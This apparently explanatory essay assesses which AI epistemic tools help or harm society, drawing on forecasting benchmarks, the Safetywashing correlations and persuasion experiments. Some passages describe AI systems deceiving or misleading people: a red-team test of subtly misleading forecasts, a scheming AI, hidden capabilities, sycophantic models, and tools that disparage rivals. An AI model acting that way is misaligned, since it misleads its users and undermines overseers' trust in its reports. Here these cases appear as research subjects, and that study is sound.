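Finnveden accepts that all four have exceptions. Weather forecasters work on understanding, yet they get feedback every day and use very precise mathematics. Planning a nuclear power station counts as building, but it requires geology, law and public consent. He claims only that the differences hold often enough to leave some room for advancing one side ahead of the other. His first reason also explains why understanding tends to improve more slowly.

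Researchers could give the same AI system to policy analysts and to engineers and compare how much it improves each group's work. They could also track how models' scores on forecasting tests change relative to their scores on coding tests.

The contrast between understanding and building fails where understanding directly helps people build. A chemist who can predict which compounds will fail needs fewer experiments to find one that works, whether she wants a medicine or a poison. The contrast also fits badly with Bostrom's original list of technologies to develop early, which includes things people build, such as vaccines, sensors and diagnostics. It is therefore a rough guide to which fields carry more risk, but a poor way to judge a particular invention.

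### Knowledge that people can use

Finnveden's third contrast is between knowledge that developers can get out of an AI system for their own purposes and knowledge that only the system can use. He imagines an AI trained to predict the stock market. It might develop powerful methods and interesting hypotheses about the world, but its developer would see only a list of projected prices. If the system had goals of its own, it could act on abilities that nobody knew it had.

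Such a gap is a problem even if no system ever turns against its developers, because people could use an AI's full abilities only for goals they can measure.

Finnveden would test this with forecasts of events up to a year away, so that researchers could check the outcomes soon enough. In some studies, researchers would try to get the best forecasts they can. In others, a "red team" playing the attacker would make the AI's advice as subtly misleading as possible and see whether the people receiving it noticed. If those people ended up believing terrible forecasts, they should assume that a scheming AI could also mislead them about more distant events.

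Such tests can show that people are easy to fool, but not that they would catch every deception, because a real system might use tricks the red team never thought of. We also can't infer from success on this contrast what developers will do with the knowledge. If a company learns to extract everything a model knows about voters, it can use that to inform or manipulate them.

Finnveden thinks three related lines of research would help with all of his contrasts. Scalable oversight strengthens human supervisors, usually by giving them AI assistance. Weak-to-strong generalisation is the study of how a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model's answers to match the information it has learned when nobody can check those answers. With these methods, people could accept an AI's conclusion after checking a sample of the steps behind it, even if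 they distrusted its unsupported statements.

### Attack, defence and universal access

The fourth test is whether attackers or defenders gain more from a tool. Researchers could run an exercise with both sides, first without the tool and then with it, and compare the damage. The result can depend on what they hold fixed. In an invented example, scammers send 1,000 messages and 2% of them work, which makes 20 victims. AI writing raises the success rate to 6%, but an AI filter stops 80% of the messages, so the number of victims falls to 12 and defenders appear to have gained more. But if AI also lets the scammers send 10,000 messages, there are 120 victims. A fair test has to let the volume change, because cheap labour is a large part of what AI offers an attacker.

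The fifth test is whether the benefit survives when everyone has the tool. An advice tool that helps one voter decide still helps her when every other voter has one. A campaign's chatbot loses much of its value to the campaign once the opposing candidate has one too, and voters are then subject to persuasion from both. To measure this, researchers would have to give a tool to whole towns or markets and compare them with others that lack it, since a trial on scattered individuals shows only what early users gain. Universal use can also create new problems, because ministries that all rely on the same forecasting tool will all make the same mistake at once.

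The table applies the five tests to six tools. The entries are judgements about typical designs, not measurements. A consultation summariser condenses the thousands of responses a government may receive when it asks the public about a proposal. An engagement-ranked feed orders posts by how likely users are to click on or react to them.

| Tool | True or any persuasion | Understanding or building | Usable knowledge | Attack or defence | If everyone has it |
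|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature-review assistant | Good if readers can follow each claim to its source | Understanding, but builders read papers too | Good, since readers can retrace its steps | Mixed; depends on the field | Benefit survives |
| Geopolitical forecaster | Good once it has a public record | Understanding | Partial, since a bare probability hides the reasons | Mixed; depends on the user | Survives for avoiding mistakes, not for beating rivals |
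| Consultation summariser | Uncertain, since a slanted summary is hard to spot | Understanding | Good if officials check samples | Weak against floods of machine-written responses | Benefit survives |
| Debunking chatbot | Poor without a rule to be accurate | Neither | Fairly good, since users can check its claims | Mixed; new instructions reverse its purpose | Survives if most versions stay accurate |
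| Engagement-ranked feed | Poor, since false posts also get clicks | Neither | Poor, since users can't see why a post appears | Helps anyone who writes gripping falsehoods | Mostly cancels out, as feeds compete for the same hours |
| Automated AI researcher | Depends on what it works on | Building | Poor if it outpaces its reviewers | Mixed; defenders gain only if safety work keeps up | Everyone has less time to prepare |

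The literature-review assistant does best and the engagement-ranked feed worst, which few people would dispute. The rankings of the other four depend on who uses them and how.

### Three hard cases

Suppose an investment fund uses the geopolitical forecaster to trade oil. Its profit comes largely from traders with worse forecasts, so that profit would disappear if they all had the same tool. The public would still benefit, because oil prices would reflect the better forecast. A small importing country, for example, could estimate the risk of a blockade from the price without having its own forecaster.

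Military planners could use the same forecaster to find when a neighbouring country is least able to resist. The forecaster might also prevent a war if both governments had it. If each believes it has a 70% chance of winning, at least one is wrong, because their chances can't add up to more than 100%. A forecast that both trusted could reveal the mistake before they fought. Finnveden thinks it could be essential for several powerful groups, such as AI companies, governments and opposition parties, to get strong epistemic tools at about the same time so that they can check one another. This reasoning partly applies to rival states, though a shared forecast of an easy victory would do little to help the weaker one.

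A model of public opinion is harder to classify. A ministry could use it to learn which groups a tax reform would hurt and what they would object to, but a campaign could also use it to test thousands of messages on simulated voters overnight. Although the tool belongs on the understanding side of Finnveden's contrast, it can supply the quick feedback that makes persuasion more effective. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) built training environments from records of people persuading one another, and even small language models became significantly more persuasive by practising in them. A ministry can get most of what it needs from predictions about broad groups, while a campaign gains more from predictions about individuals, so a developer who offers only group predictions keeps much of the benefit and reduces the risk.

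"Research" is the broadest of the three labels. An assistant that reads medical papers can share nearly all its code with one that reads machine-learning papers, and the second speeds up AI development. Even work on forecasting can speed it up. To test methods of long-range forecasting, researchers would like a capable model trained without any information about the last hundred years. So little text survives from before then that they would have to train it mostly on synthetic data, which is text generated by other models. Finnveden advises against working out how to do this, because the method would be very useful for AI capabilities in general, and capabilities researchers will probably look for it anyway. A funder can apply the same reasoning to any research tool by finding out whose work it would speed up.

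### One model behind all the tools

All these tests assume that someone can advance one ability without advancing another. The most serious objection is that a single general-purpose model has all these abilities. If the next model is better than the last at forecasting, persuading, writing code and explaining biology, choosing which applications to build may achieve little.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence for this in *Safetywashing*. They gave each of 26 chat models a capabilities score based on twelve benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. The score was the weighted sum of benchmark results that best separated the models, and it captured about 71% of the variation between them. They then correlated the models' rankings on this score with their rankings on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no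 relation and −1 means the reverse order.

| What the benchmark measures | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Graduate-level science questions, used in research on scalable oversight | 0.78 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

More capable models therefore repeated fewer misconceptions, but they also flattered users more and answered questions about biological weapons more accurately. Ren and colleagues called presenting general progress as safety progress "safetywashing" and recommended reporting how strongly each new safety benchmark correlates with capabilities.

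A developer could build a more accurate forecaster and advertise it as a more honest one, because a common measure of calibration also rewards accuracy. If a model is calibrated, 70% of the statements to which it gives a 70% chance are true. Researchers often judge calibration by the Brier score. Suppose one model gives every yes-or-no statement a 50% chance of being true, and half of them are. Another gives 90% to a set of statements of which 90% are true. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second gets a better Brier score, 0.09 against 0.25, because it is more accurate. Across models, Ren and colleagues found that performance on the Brier score had a correlation of about 0.96 with accuracy. For a measure that removes this effect, the correlation was only 0.20.

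These results are a problem for Finnveden's hope that scalable oversight will favour understanding over building, because the benchmarks researchers use for scalable oversight mostly track general ability. But the results concern only the benchmarks, so a method of supervision could still help more with policy questions than with coding. Testing it on science questions would not show this.

Newer models show much the same pattern. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed the 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks of a public leaderboard from July 2026. A single factor accounted for about 75% of the variation the benchmarks share. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also reports 75%, for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Both used data from the same organisation, Artificial Analysis, so their agreement is weaker confirmation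 than it would be if the data came from separate sources.

Abilities can be strongly correlated across models and still be separable. Among children, for example, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age. Release date may explain the correlation among models' abilities in a similar way, because each year developers use more computing power, better data and better methods, which improve all the abilities together. Zhu found that the main factor tracked release date closely. After he adjusted for date, its share fell from about 75% to 60%, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change.

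Zhu also tried to predict each model's score on one benchmark from its scores on the others. For four benchmarks of paid professional and agentic work, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and a version with several factors explained 81%. The improvement disappeared with a different family of statistical methods, which fitted the data less well. So the scores show some structure beyond general ability, but not much. The leaderboard covers areas such as academic knowledge, coding and following instructions, but has no tests of persuasion or forecasting, the capabilities that matter most here.

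### Forecasting and persuasion against general ability

Forecasting skill follows general ability less closely than scores on academic tests do. *ForecastBench* (2024) found a correlation of 0.68 between models' forecasting accuracy and their ratings in Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) had models predict the course of a computer strategy game, and found a correlation of 0.48 between their accuracy and their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

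The pattern is similar for predicting the results of studies that follow people over time. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) reports that general performance accounts for about 60% of the differences between models on this task, but that skill at programming and multi-step reasoning hardly matters, while calibration and general knowledge matter more. It also estimates that a further 5% improvement would take over 1,000 times as much computing power. If that is right, bigger models alone won't produce better forecasters of this kind, so targeted funding could make a difference.

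In some cases, more capable models forecast worse. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked models for a range of possible values and scored the whole range. In the strategy game, more capable models did better when forecasting 30 turns ahead (a correlation of 0.67 with the Epoch index) but worse at 210 turns (−0.42). The same reversal appeared in simulated epidemics and in real data on measles, COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation. These series grow faster and faster and may then suddenly turn. The stronger models recognised the growth and extended it too far. One model, forecasting Brazilian inflation in the 1980s, mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but then followed the trend and predicted values about seven million times too high.

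When the researchers replaced accelerating growth with steady growth, the stronger models did better again, even though the series still crashed. The problem also disappeared when they turned the same forecasts into yes-or-no questions about a single threshold, the format most forecasting benchmarks use. A developer could therefore release a forecaster that has excellent benchmark scores but fails in the emergencies when a government would most want it. Telling the models what the numbers represented solved the problem for COVID-19 but not for hyperinflation, so better prompts aren't a reliable fix.

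Persuasiveness also varies separately from general ability. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found Grok 4 the least persuasive of the models they compared, although its developer had reported that it scored about twice as high on a hard general examination as a leading rival from a few months earlier. They still attribute the overall rise in persuasiveness to general progress, since older models had been only as persuasive as campaign advertisements. Developers can also raise persuasiveness deliberately, as Cheng and You did. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), such training made models more persuasive and slightly less accurate.

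The objection is therefore right about most academic and professional skills but overstated for forecasting and persuasion. This is only partly good news, because if people can train persuasion separately, a funder can decline to support it but a campaign can just as easily develop it.

### What still differs between applications

Even if every tool runs on the same model, each also needs other components, which differ from one application to another.

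For example, some choices about training data would help forecasting researchers but be of no use to a company building a persuasive chatbot. If a model's training data stopped at a certain date, researchers could test its forecasts on later events. A developer could produce a series of such models by training on documents in chronological order. Finnveden points out that the developer would have to commit to this before a large training run begins, and that someone should first check on small models whether it damages their abilities.

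An evaluation method can also be more useful to people who build policy tools than to advertisers. A policy adviser should be able to say what would happen if a government did something, but such answers usually can't be scored because only one history takes place. Lee and colleagues were able to score them in a strategy game by copying a saved game, turning one country into a republic, running the game on and comparing the forecasts with the result. They present this as a demonstration in a very simplified world.

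Product design can change a tool's effect without changing the model, as when the debunking chatbot was instructed to argue accurately. Developers can also limit access, as AI companies already do with some cybersecurity tools.

These differences give funders considerable influence over which tools people use, but less over which tools can be built. Anyone who can write a chatbot's instructions can delete the line about accuracy, and Cheng and You's results with small models suggest that restricting the largest ones won't contain persuasive AI. Funding a better general model speeds up everything that runs on it, while funding a test of policy forecasts, or a dataset that only forecasters want, probably has much less spillover, although nobody has measured it.

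### How a helpful tool can turn harmful

A tool can pass every test when it is released and still do harm later. One of the two dangers of this kind that Forethought considers most serious is that powerful tools steer people's thinking away from the truth without anyone noticing. Developers can compare a forecasting tool's predictions with events, but they have no such check for a philosophy tool. Even without hostile goals, one trained on what users find helpful may give explanations that feel satisfying without clarifying anything.

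Some of the resulting mistakes could be enormous. For example, Forethought suggests that people could hand the future over to digital minds that aren't conscious, or mistreat digital minds that are.

Using AI systems to judge other AI systems may only move the problem to the judges. Suppose the first judge is wrong in 2% of cases, and each generation of judges helps to train the next. After five generations, the error rate would be about 0.06% if each generation halves it, but about 15% if each generation increases it by half. Forethought doesn't know how to ensure that errors shrink, and wants researchers to study how current tools fail and what accuracy means for questions without agreed answers.

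The second danger is that people come to trust a poor tool and don't easily switch to a better one. Someone with an agenda might build a supposedly neutral adviser to manipulate its users. Forethought thinks it more likely that a mediocre product will win users' trust first, and that commercial pressure will lead its makers to have it praise itself and disparage its rivals. Users may not notice, because greater accuracy doesn't reliably earn a tool more trust. In one of Costello and colleagues' experiments, people's trust in AI rose slightly more after a chatbot argued for a conspiracy theory than after it argued against one.

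Forethought is especially concerned about tools that track misinformation. Building a good one currently takes editorial judgement and expertise, and responsible organisations tend to have more of both. As AI takes over the development work, computing power will matter more, and irresponsible organisations can buy that too. Forethought recommends making tools open to inspection, so that outsiders can settle disputes about which ones deserve trust. It also warns that if everyone who worries about entrenched trust holds back, people who don't worry about it will take the early lead.

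Unequal access is a further danger. Whoever has the best forecasts can use them to gain money or influence, then spend the proceeds on better forecasts. Whether such a lead lasts depends partly on what people want from the tool, as Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show mathematically. Suppose two developers start with the same effective computing power *C*, which counts improvements in hardware and methods as well as spending. The leader's grows by a factor of *b* each year and the cheaper developer's by a smaller factor *a*. If *P* is performance, the gap after *t* years is

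$$P(b^tC) - P(a^tC)$$

If performance has a ceiling, both developers approach it and the gap eventually closes. If performance rises with the logarithm of computing power, the gap is *t*(log *b* − log *a*), which grows every year. The same ability can fit either description. A voter who wants correct answers to simple questions about the candidates' records will eventually do nearly as well with a cheap model, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. For someone who wants to plan as far ahead as possible, there may be no ceiling, and the richest users could stay ahead indefinitely. Fogelson and colleagues mention that rhetorical persuasiveness might fit either description. Even where the gap eventually closes, the result doesn't show how soon, and a few years' lead in forecasting could matter a good deal.

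Finally, people who rely on AI tools may gradually lose the ability to reason without them, and researchers have begun to measure this loss. Forethought lists this as a lesser worry in itself, but one that makes the others worse. An analyst who has stopped reading studies is less likely to notice when AI summaries of them become biased. She is also less able to choose a better tool, because comparing tools takes some of the judgement she has handed over to the one she uses.

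## What benchmarks show about which capabilities came first

If AI improves fastest where feedback is quick, it should have matched people at winning clicks and changing minds before it matched them at forecasting and research. The prediction was right about clicks, since by the early 2010s websites were already using machine learning to choose the adverts and posts each visitor was most likely to click on, which no human editor could do for millions of people at once. To test the rest of the prediction, we need to know when AI matched people at the other capabilities. Forecasting has the clearest record of any epistemic tool, because events eventually show who was right.

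### How researchers score a forecast

In early 2026 Metaculus, a forecasting website, asked competing AI systems whether OpenAI would file the first documents for a stock-market listing before 15 March. Suppose one system gave a 10% chance and another gave 40%. If OpenAI didn't file, their Brier scores, where lower is better, would be 0.1² = 0.01 and 0.4² = 0.16. If it did, they would be 0.9² = 0.81 and 0.6² = 0.36. The bolder forecast would therefore score 0.15 better than the other if OpenAI didn't file, but 0.45 worse if it did.

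The Brier score rewards people for saying what they believe. If an event has probability *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first term on the right is the forecaster's own error, which disappears only when *q* equals *p*. The second comes from chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. Even a perfect forecaster receives an average penalty of 0.16 on an event with a 20% chance, but only about 0.02 on one with a 2% chance. Forecasters can therefore get excellent averages by answering easy questions, so comparing two forecasters is fair only if their questions were equally hard.

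### Catching up with the crowd and the superforecasters

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, built one of the first systems to come close to human forecasters. It searched for news, used language models to reason about what it found, and averaged their answers. On 914 yes-or-no questions from five forecasting sites, it had a Brier score of 0.179, against 0.149 for the combined forecast of the sites' users (lower is better). Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the system closed about 70% of the gap between that baseline and the crowd.

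Later in 2024, Phan and colleagues claimed that their system had overtaken the crowd, scoring 0.0934 against 0.0952 on 177 Metaculus questions (lower is better). *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of eleven Metaculus analyses, gives reasons to doubt this. The system beat the crowd only after a statistical adjustment that the researchers didn't apply to the crowd, and without it the system scored 0.0999. The questions were also about past events, so the system's searches may have turned up articles written after the outcome was known. Halawi tested the system on different questions and didn't reproduce the result.

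Researchers can't solve this problem by telling a model to ignore what it has learned. One experiment cited in the synthesis found a 52% gap in Brier scores between models told to ignore an outcome they had learned and models that had never learned it.

ForecastBench asks only about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in a model's training data. Software generates its "dataset questions" from regularly updated data, such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. Its "market questions" come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often require judgement about a one-off event.

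The human standard on ForecastBench comes from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. In a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

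When ForecastBench began in 2024, the superforecasters ranked first and the general public's median forecast came second, ahead of every language model. By October 2025 the public's median forecast had dropped to 22nd. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) gave the best model, GPT-4.5, a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters. A forecaster who always gave the right answer a 72% chance would score about 0.08, and one who always gave it 68% would score about 0.10.

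The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, extended the trend linearly and projected that models would catch up in late 2026. Its later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the date at November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. It also projected parity in June 2026 on dataset questions and in August 2026 on market questions. These dates are rough, since they have both halves of the benchmark reaching parity before the benchmark as a whole.

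AI systems reached this level slightly early. They matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the benchmark as a whole. The best system came from the company Cassi AI, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review the reasoning. It was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

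"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". For the xAI and Google DeepMind entries, the institute calculated *p*-values of 0.14 to 0.16, so a system exactly as good as the superforecasters would fall at least that far behind by chance about one time in seven. Cassi's *p*-value was 0.41, which is better evidence of parity but is still consistent with a small gap in either direction.

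The human scores also date from 2024, when the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions. It uses a statistical adjustment to compare the superforecasters with models that answered entirely different questions. The institute acknowledges that this comparison becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) gives this weakness more weight. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in the answer, but its objections deserve attention. The people in the 2024 round worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers, and earlier trials found that teams do better. Good Judgment also points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. A tool that repeats the market price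 gives its user no new information, however good its score. Nobody has established how much the newest systems rely on such prices.

### Contests against people answering at the same time

To avoid relying on old human scores, Metaculus recruits ten of its best forecasters, whom it calls Pros, to compete with AI bots on new questions. The bots can't see the Pros' answers. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions that resolved between January and May, and the Pros answered 99 of them. Depending on the question, forecasters gave the probability of a yes-or-no event, chose among several options, or estimated a number, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter.

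Metaculus compares a team made up of the best ten bots with the team of Pros. Its score is based on the logarithm of the probability that each team gave to what actually happened. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −10 means that the bots gave the actual outcome roughly 10% less probability than the Pros did, and 0 means a tie. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores for every season in which the two teams met:

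| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots made no visible progress against the Pros in the first four seasons, then closed nearly all of the gap within a year. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, warns against treating the spring result as a tie, because 99 questions are too few to show one. The Pros did better on 64% of those questions, but when the bots won, they often won by a larger margin.

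Combining forecasts also helped the bots. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.5 against the Pro team. When Metaculus scored bots and Pros individually, nine of the ten Pros ranked above every bot in spring, but only four did by summer.

The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest that anyone can enter, with new questions every week. On 5 September 2026 an AI won a seasonal Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Hundreds of entrants predicted such things as the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would infect at least five people who hadn't been passengers on a particular ship. The Hindustan Times notes that the people who enter aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) likens such results to exhibition matches. A forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen wrote it shortly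 before the Cup ended. The Cup is therefore weaker evidence than the contests with the Pros, but all of these results are consistent.

The winning bot is also some evidence about whether funders can change the order in which tools arrive. Jeffrey Liang built it in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat four start-ups that had raised over $15 million between them. Like most of the best bots, it needed only new software around existing general models.

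In a tournament in autumn 2025, the five best bots with this software, or scaffolding, beat a bot without it by 5 to 11 points per question. Models without scaffolding were gaining about 0.9 points a month, so *AI forecasting in 2026* values good scaffolding at around nine months of progress. This is probably too high for a typical project, because the top five of many bots will have been both better and luckier than most. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) puts general models about six months behind specialised forecasters. Either lead could change which of two capabilities arrives first, but people building persuasive systems can write scaffolding too.

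### Mathematics and coding

Ought counted theoretical research among the tasks that are hard to check. Mathematics is highly theoretical, yet AI improved at it very quickly once researchers wrote difficult problems with answers that a computer could check.

FrontierMath is a collection of such problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, as the technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch's revision dealt with errors in 42% of problems across all levels of FrontierMath, and the early models may have lost marks for correct answers. But the corrections can't plausibly account for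 most of the rise.

Coding also gives quick feedback, since a program either passes its tests or doesn't. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaCode ranked near the middle in programming contests. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems from the world finals of the main university contest, one more than the best human team solved.

These results fit Wei's rule that AI learns fastest where people can easily check solutions. They also show that slow progress in a subject can become fast once someone finds a way to check answers in it. But FrontierMath only tests whether a model can answer the questions it is given. Mathematicians also have to decide which questions are worth asking, and nobody has a set of correct answers to check those decisions against.

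### When AI matched ordinary people and experts

The dates for persuasion come from experiments rather than a running benchmark. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade Humans on Political Issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2023) found that messages from GPT-3 changed people's views roughly as much as messages from ordinary people did. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters.

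The table gives the earliest reasonably clear result for each capability. "Ordinary people" means people without special skill in the task, except in coding, where it means the average contestant.

| Capability | Matched ordinary people | Matched experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2022, on school competition problems | July 2025, at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad; no direct human comparison for FrontierMath Tier 4 |
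| Coding | 2022, in programming contests | September 2025, in programming contests |
| Persuasion | 2023, with single written messages | June 2026, against champion debaters |
| Short-range forecasting | Between October 2024 and October 2025 | May–July 2026, on ForecastBench; near-tie with the Metaculus Pros in spring 2026 |
| Open-ended research | No measure | Not yet, on the evidence of small trials |
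| Policy analysis | No measure | No measure |

The prediction that persuasion would come first holds fairly well when AI is compared with ordinary people. AI matched their persuasive writing about two years before it matched their forecasts. For experts, the two dates are only weeks apart, too close to show which capability came first.

Persuasion may have been further ahead than the expert column suggests, because the column gives the dates of published results and a capability may exist long before anyone tests it. That delay is probably longer for persuasion, since a contest with champion debaters takes a lot of organising, whereas companies and universities score forecasting bots every few weeks. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, older models had also equalled campaign advertisements, which professionals write, so by that standard AI matched experts at persuasion before 2026.

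The table supports the claim about feedback better than the claim about persuasion. Mathematics and coding, where a computer can check an answer in seconds, came first. Short-range forecasting, which can be clearly scored within weeks or months, came later and matched the best people at about the same time as persuasion did. A funder who worried in 2022 that persuasion tools would leave forecasting tools far behind would have been mostly wrong about short-range forecasts. The worry remains for the bottom two rows because they show poor results or none.

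Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on open-ended research by giving them the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both sets of results. Two cases are weak evidence, but they fit the pattern, since the agents did well on the part of the job that is easiest to check.

### Leaked questions and distant forecasts

Benchmarks can exaggerate progress when models have already seen the questions. In February 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of whether models can fix faults in real software, and found that leading models had seen some of its problems during training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, which understates progress. Models can't have seen the outcomes of future events, so the dates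 for forecasting contests are more trustworthy than those for coding.

The forecasting contests have a different limit because their questions resolve within months. A new system joins the main ForecastBench ranking 50 days after it submits its forecasts, so its first scores reflect predictions a few weeks ahead. The Metaculus contests last about four months. Policy usually requires longer-range forecasts, which AI systems will readily produce. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes to give a probability of 7%, with sensible reasons that included the number of different viruses involved. Nobody will be able to score that forecast for more than a decade, and the system will be out of date by then.

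Hardly anyone has checked how well people forecast a decade or more ahead. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, looked for studies of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that it could learn little from them. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which could mean a chess computer or something far more capable. Others are precise enough, such as a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 (it was about 370). But the forecasters rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can calculate a Brier score. There is also usually no simple method to compare the forecasts with, such as extending the existing trend, so even a correct forecast may have been easy to make.

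The best evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts to forecast world politics and economics one to 25 years ahead. When he published his main results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due. The experts' accuracy declined towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead, though Open Philanthropy found the decline smaller than it had expected. Tetlock and colleagues (2023) later reported on forecasts of up to 25 years on two slow-moving subjects. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not changes to national borders.

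In a more recent tournament, begun in 2022, 169 people forecast long-term risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-range questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts had done about equally well. This extends the record on forecasting accuracy to about three years, but doesn't show whether either group can forecast accurately 20 years ahead.

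Skill at short-range forecasting may be a poor guide to skill at forecasting AI progress. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes how the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for instance, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of unsolved questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. Starting from past rates of change and adjusting slightly usually works well, but it may fail in a field that keeps speeding up. Some experts consulted for the paper saw the underestimates as a single run of related misses rather than a flaw in the method. The disagreement matters because forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities are among the most useful that a protective forecasting tool could provide.

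### Why policy advice has no score

A minister deciding on a reform needs to know what would happen with it and without it, but the contests mostly test predictions of what will happen. About a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, of the form "if A happens, how likely is B?", and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts its author spoke to expected that AI had gradually improved since then, but still thought it was behind the best superforecasters on such questions.

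Even a perfect answer to a conditional question could mislead the minister. Suppose a government is more likely to adopt a job-creation scheme when it expects unemployment to rise. An accurate forecaster will say that unemployment is likely to be higher if the scheme goes ahead, even if the scheme itself reduces unemployment. To isolate the scheme's effect, the forecaster would have to compare situations that are otherwise the same, including in what the government expected. An AI can work through thousands of such comparisons, and at least one company is trying this, but no study has shown how well it works. Lee and colleagues could score such answers only inside a strategy game.

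Advice also involves choosing between outcomes. If a pension reform would raise incomes after retirement by 10% and cut wages before it by 3%, a forecaster can be right about both figures without showing whether the reform is a good idea. Two economists who agree on the forecast may give opposite advice because they give different weight to wages and retirement incomes. Anyone designing a benchmark for policy advice would have to choose a weighting or leave that judgement unscored.

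## Experiments on AI persuasion

Researchers test AI persuasion by asking people what they think, having an AI try to change their minds, and asking again, because no later event shows whether the persuasion worked. Early experiments mostly used single written messages. Recent ones use live conversations with thousands of people, and some also record whether people sign a petition or donate money afterwards.

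### How the experiments work

In a typical experiment, participants first rate how much they agree with a statement, such as a proposed change to immigration policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assign each person to a treatment group, which talks to an AI that argues for the statement, or a control group, which usually talks to an AI about an unrelated subject. Everyone then rates the statement again. Suppose both groups start with an average rating of 50, and the treatment group finishes at 61 and the control group at 52. The persuasive effect is 9 points rather than 11, because the control group's ratings rose by 2 without any persuasion.

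Random assignment makes the comparison fair because two large groups chosen by chance will be similar before the conversations begin. But an average effect of 9 points could mean that everyone's views shifted a little, or that most people kept their views and a few changed sides.

Some researchers survey the same people again weeks or months later to see whether a change in opinion lasts. Participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see and answered accordingly, and a later survey helps to rule this out because they have little reason to keep it up for months.

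*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) uses the same design to test a defence. Researchers warned randomly chosen participants before an AI tried to persuade them. In one study, a third group received the warning and also learned what that particular AI was trying to achieve. As the title indicates, the warning gave some protection.

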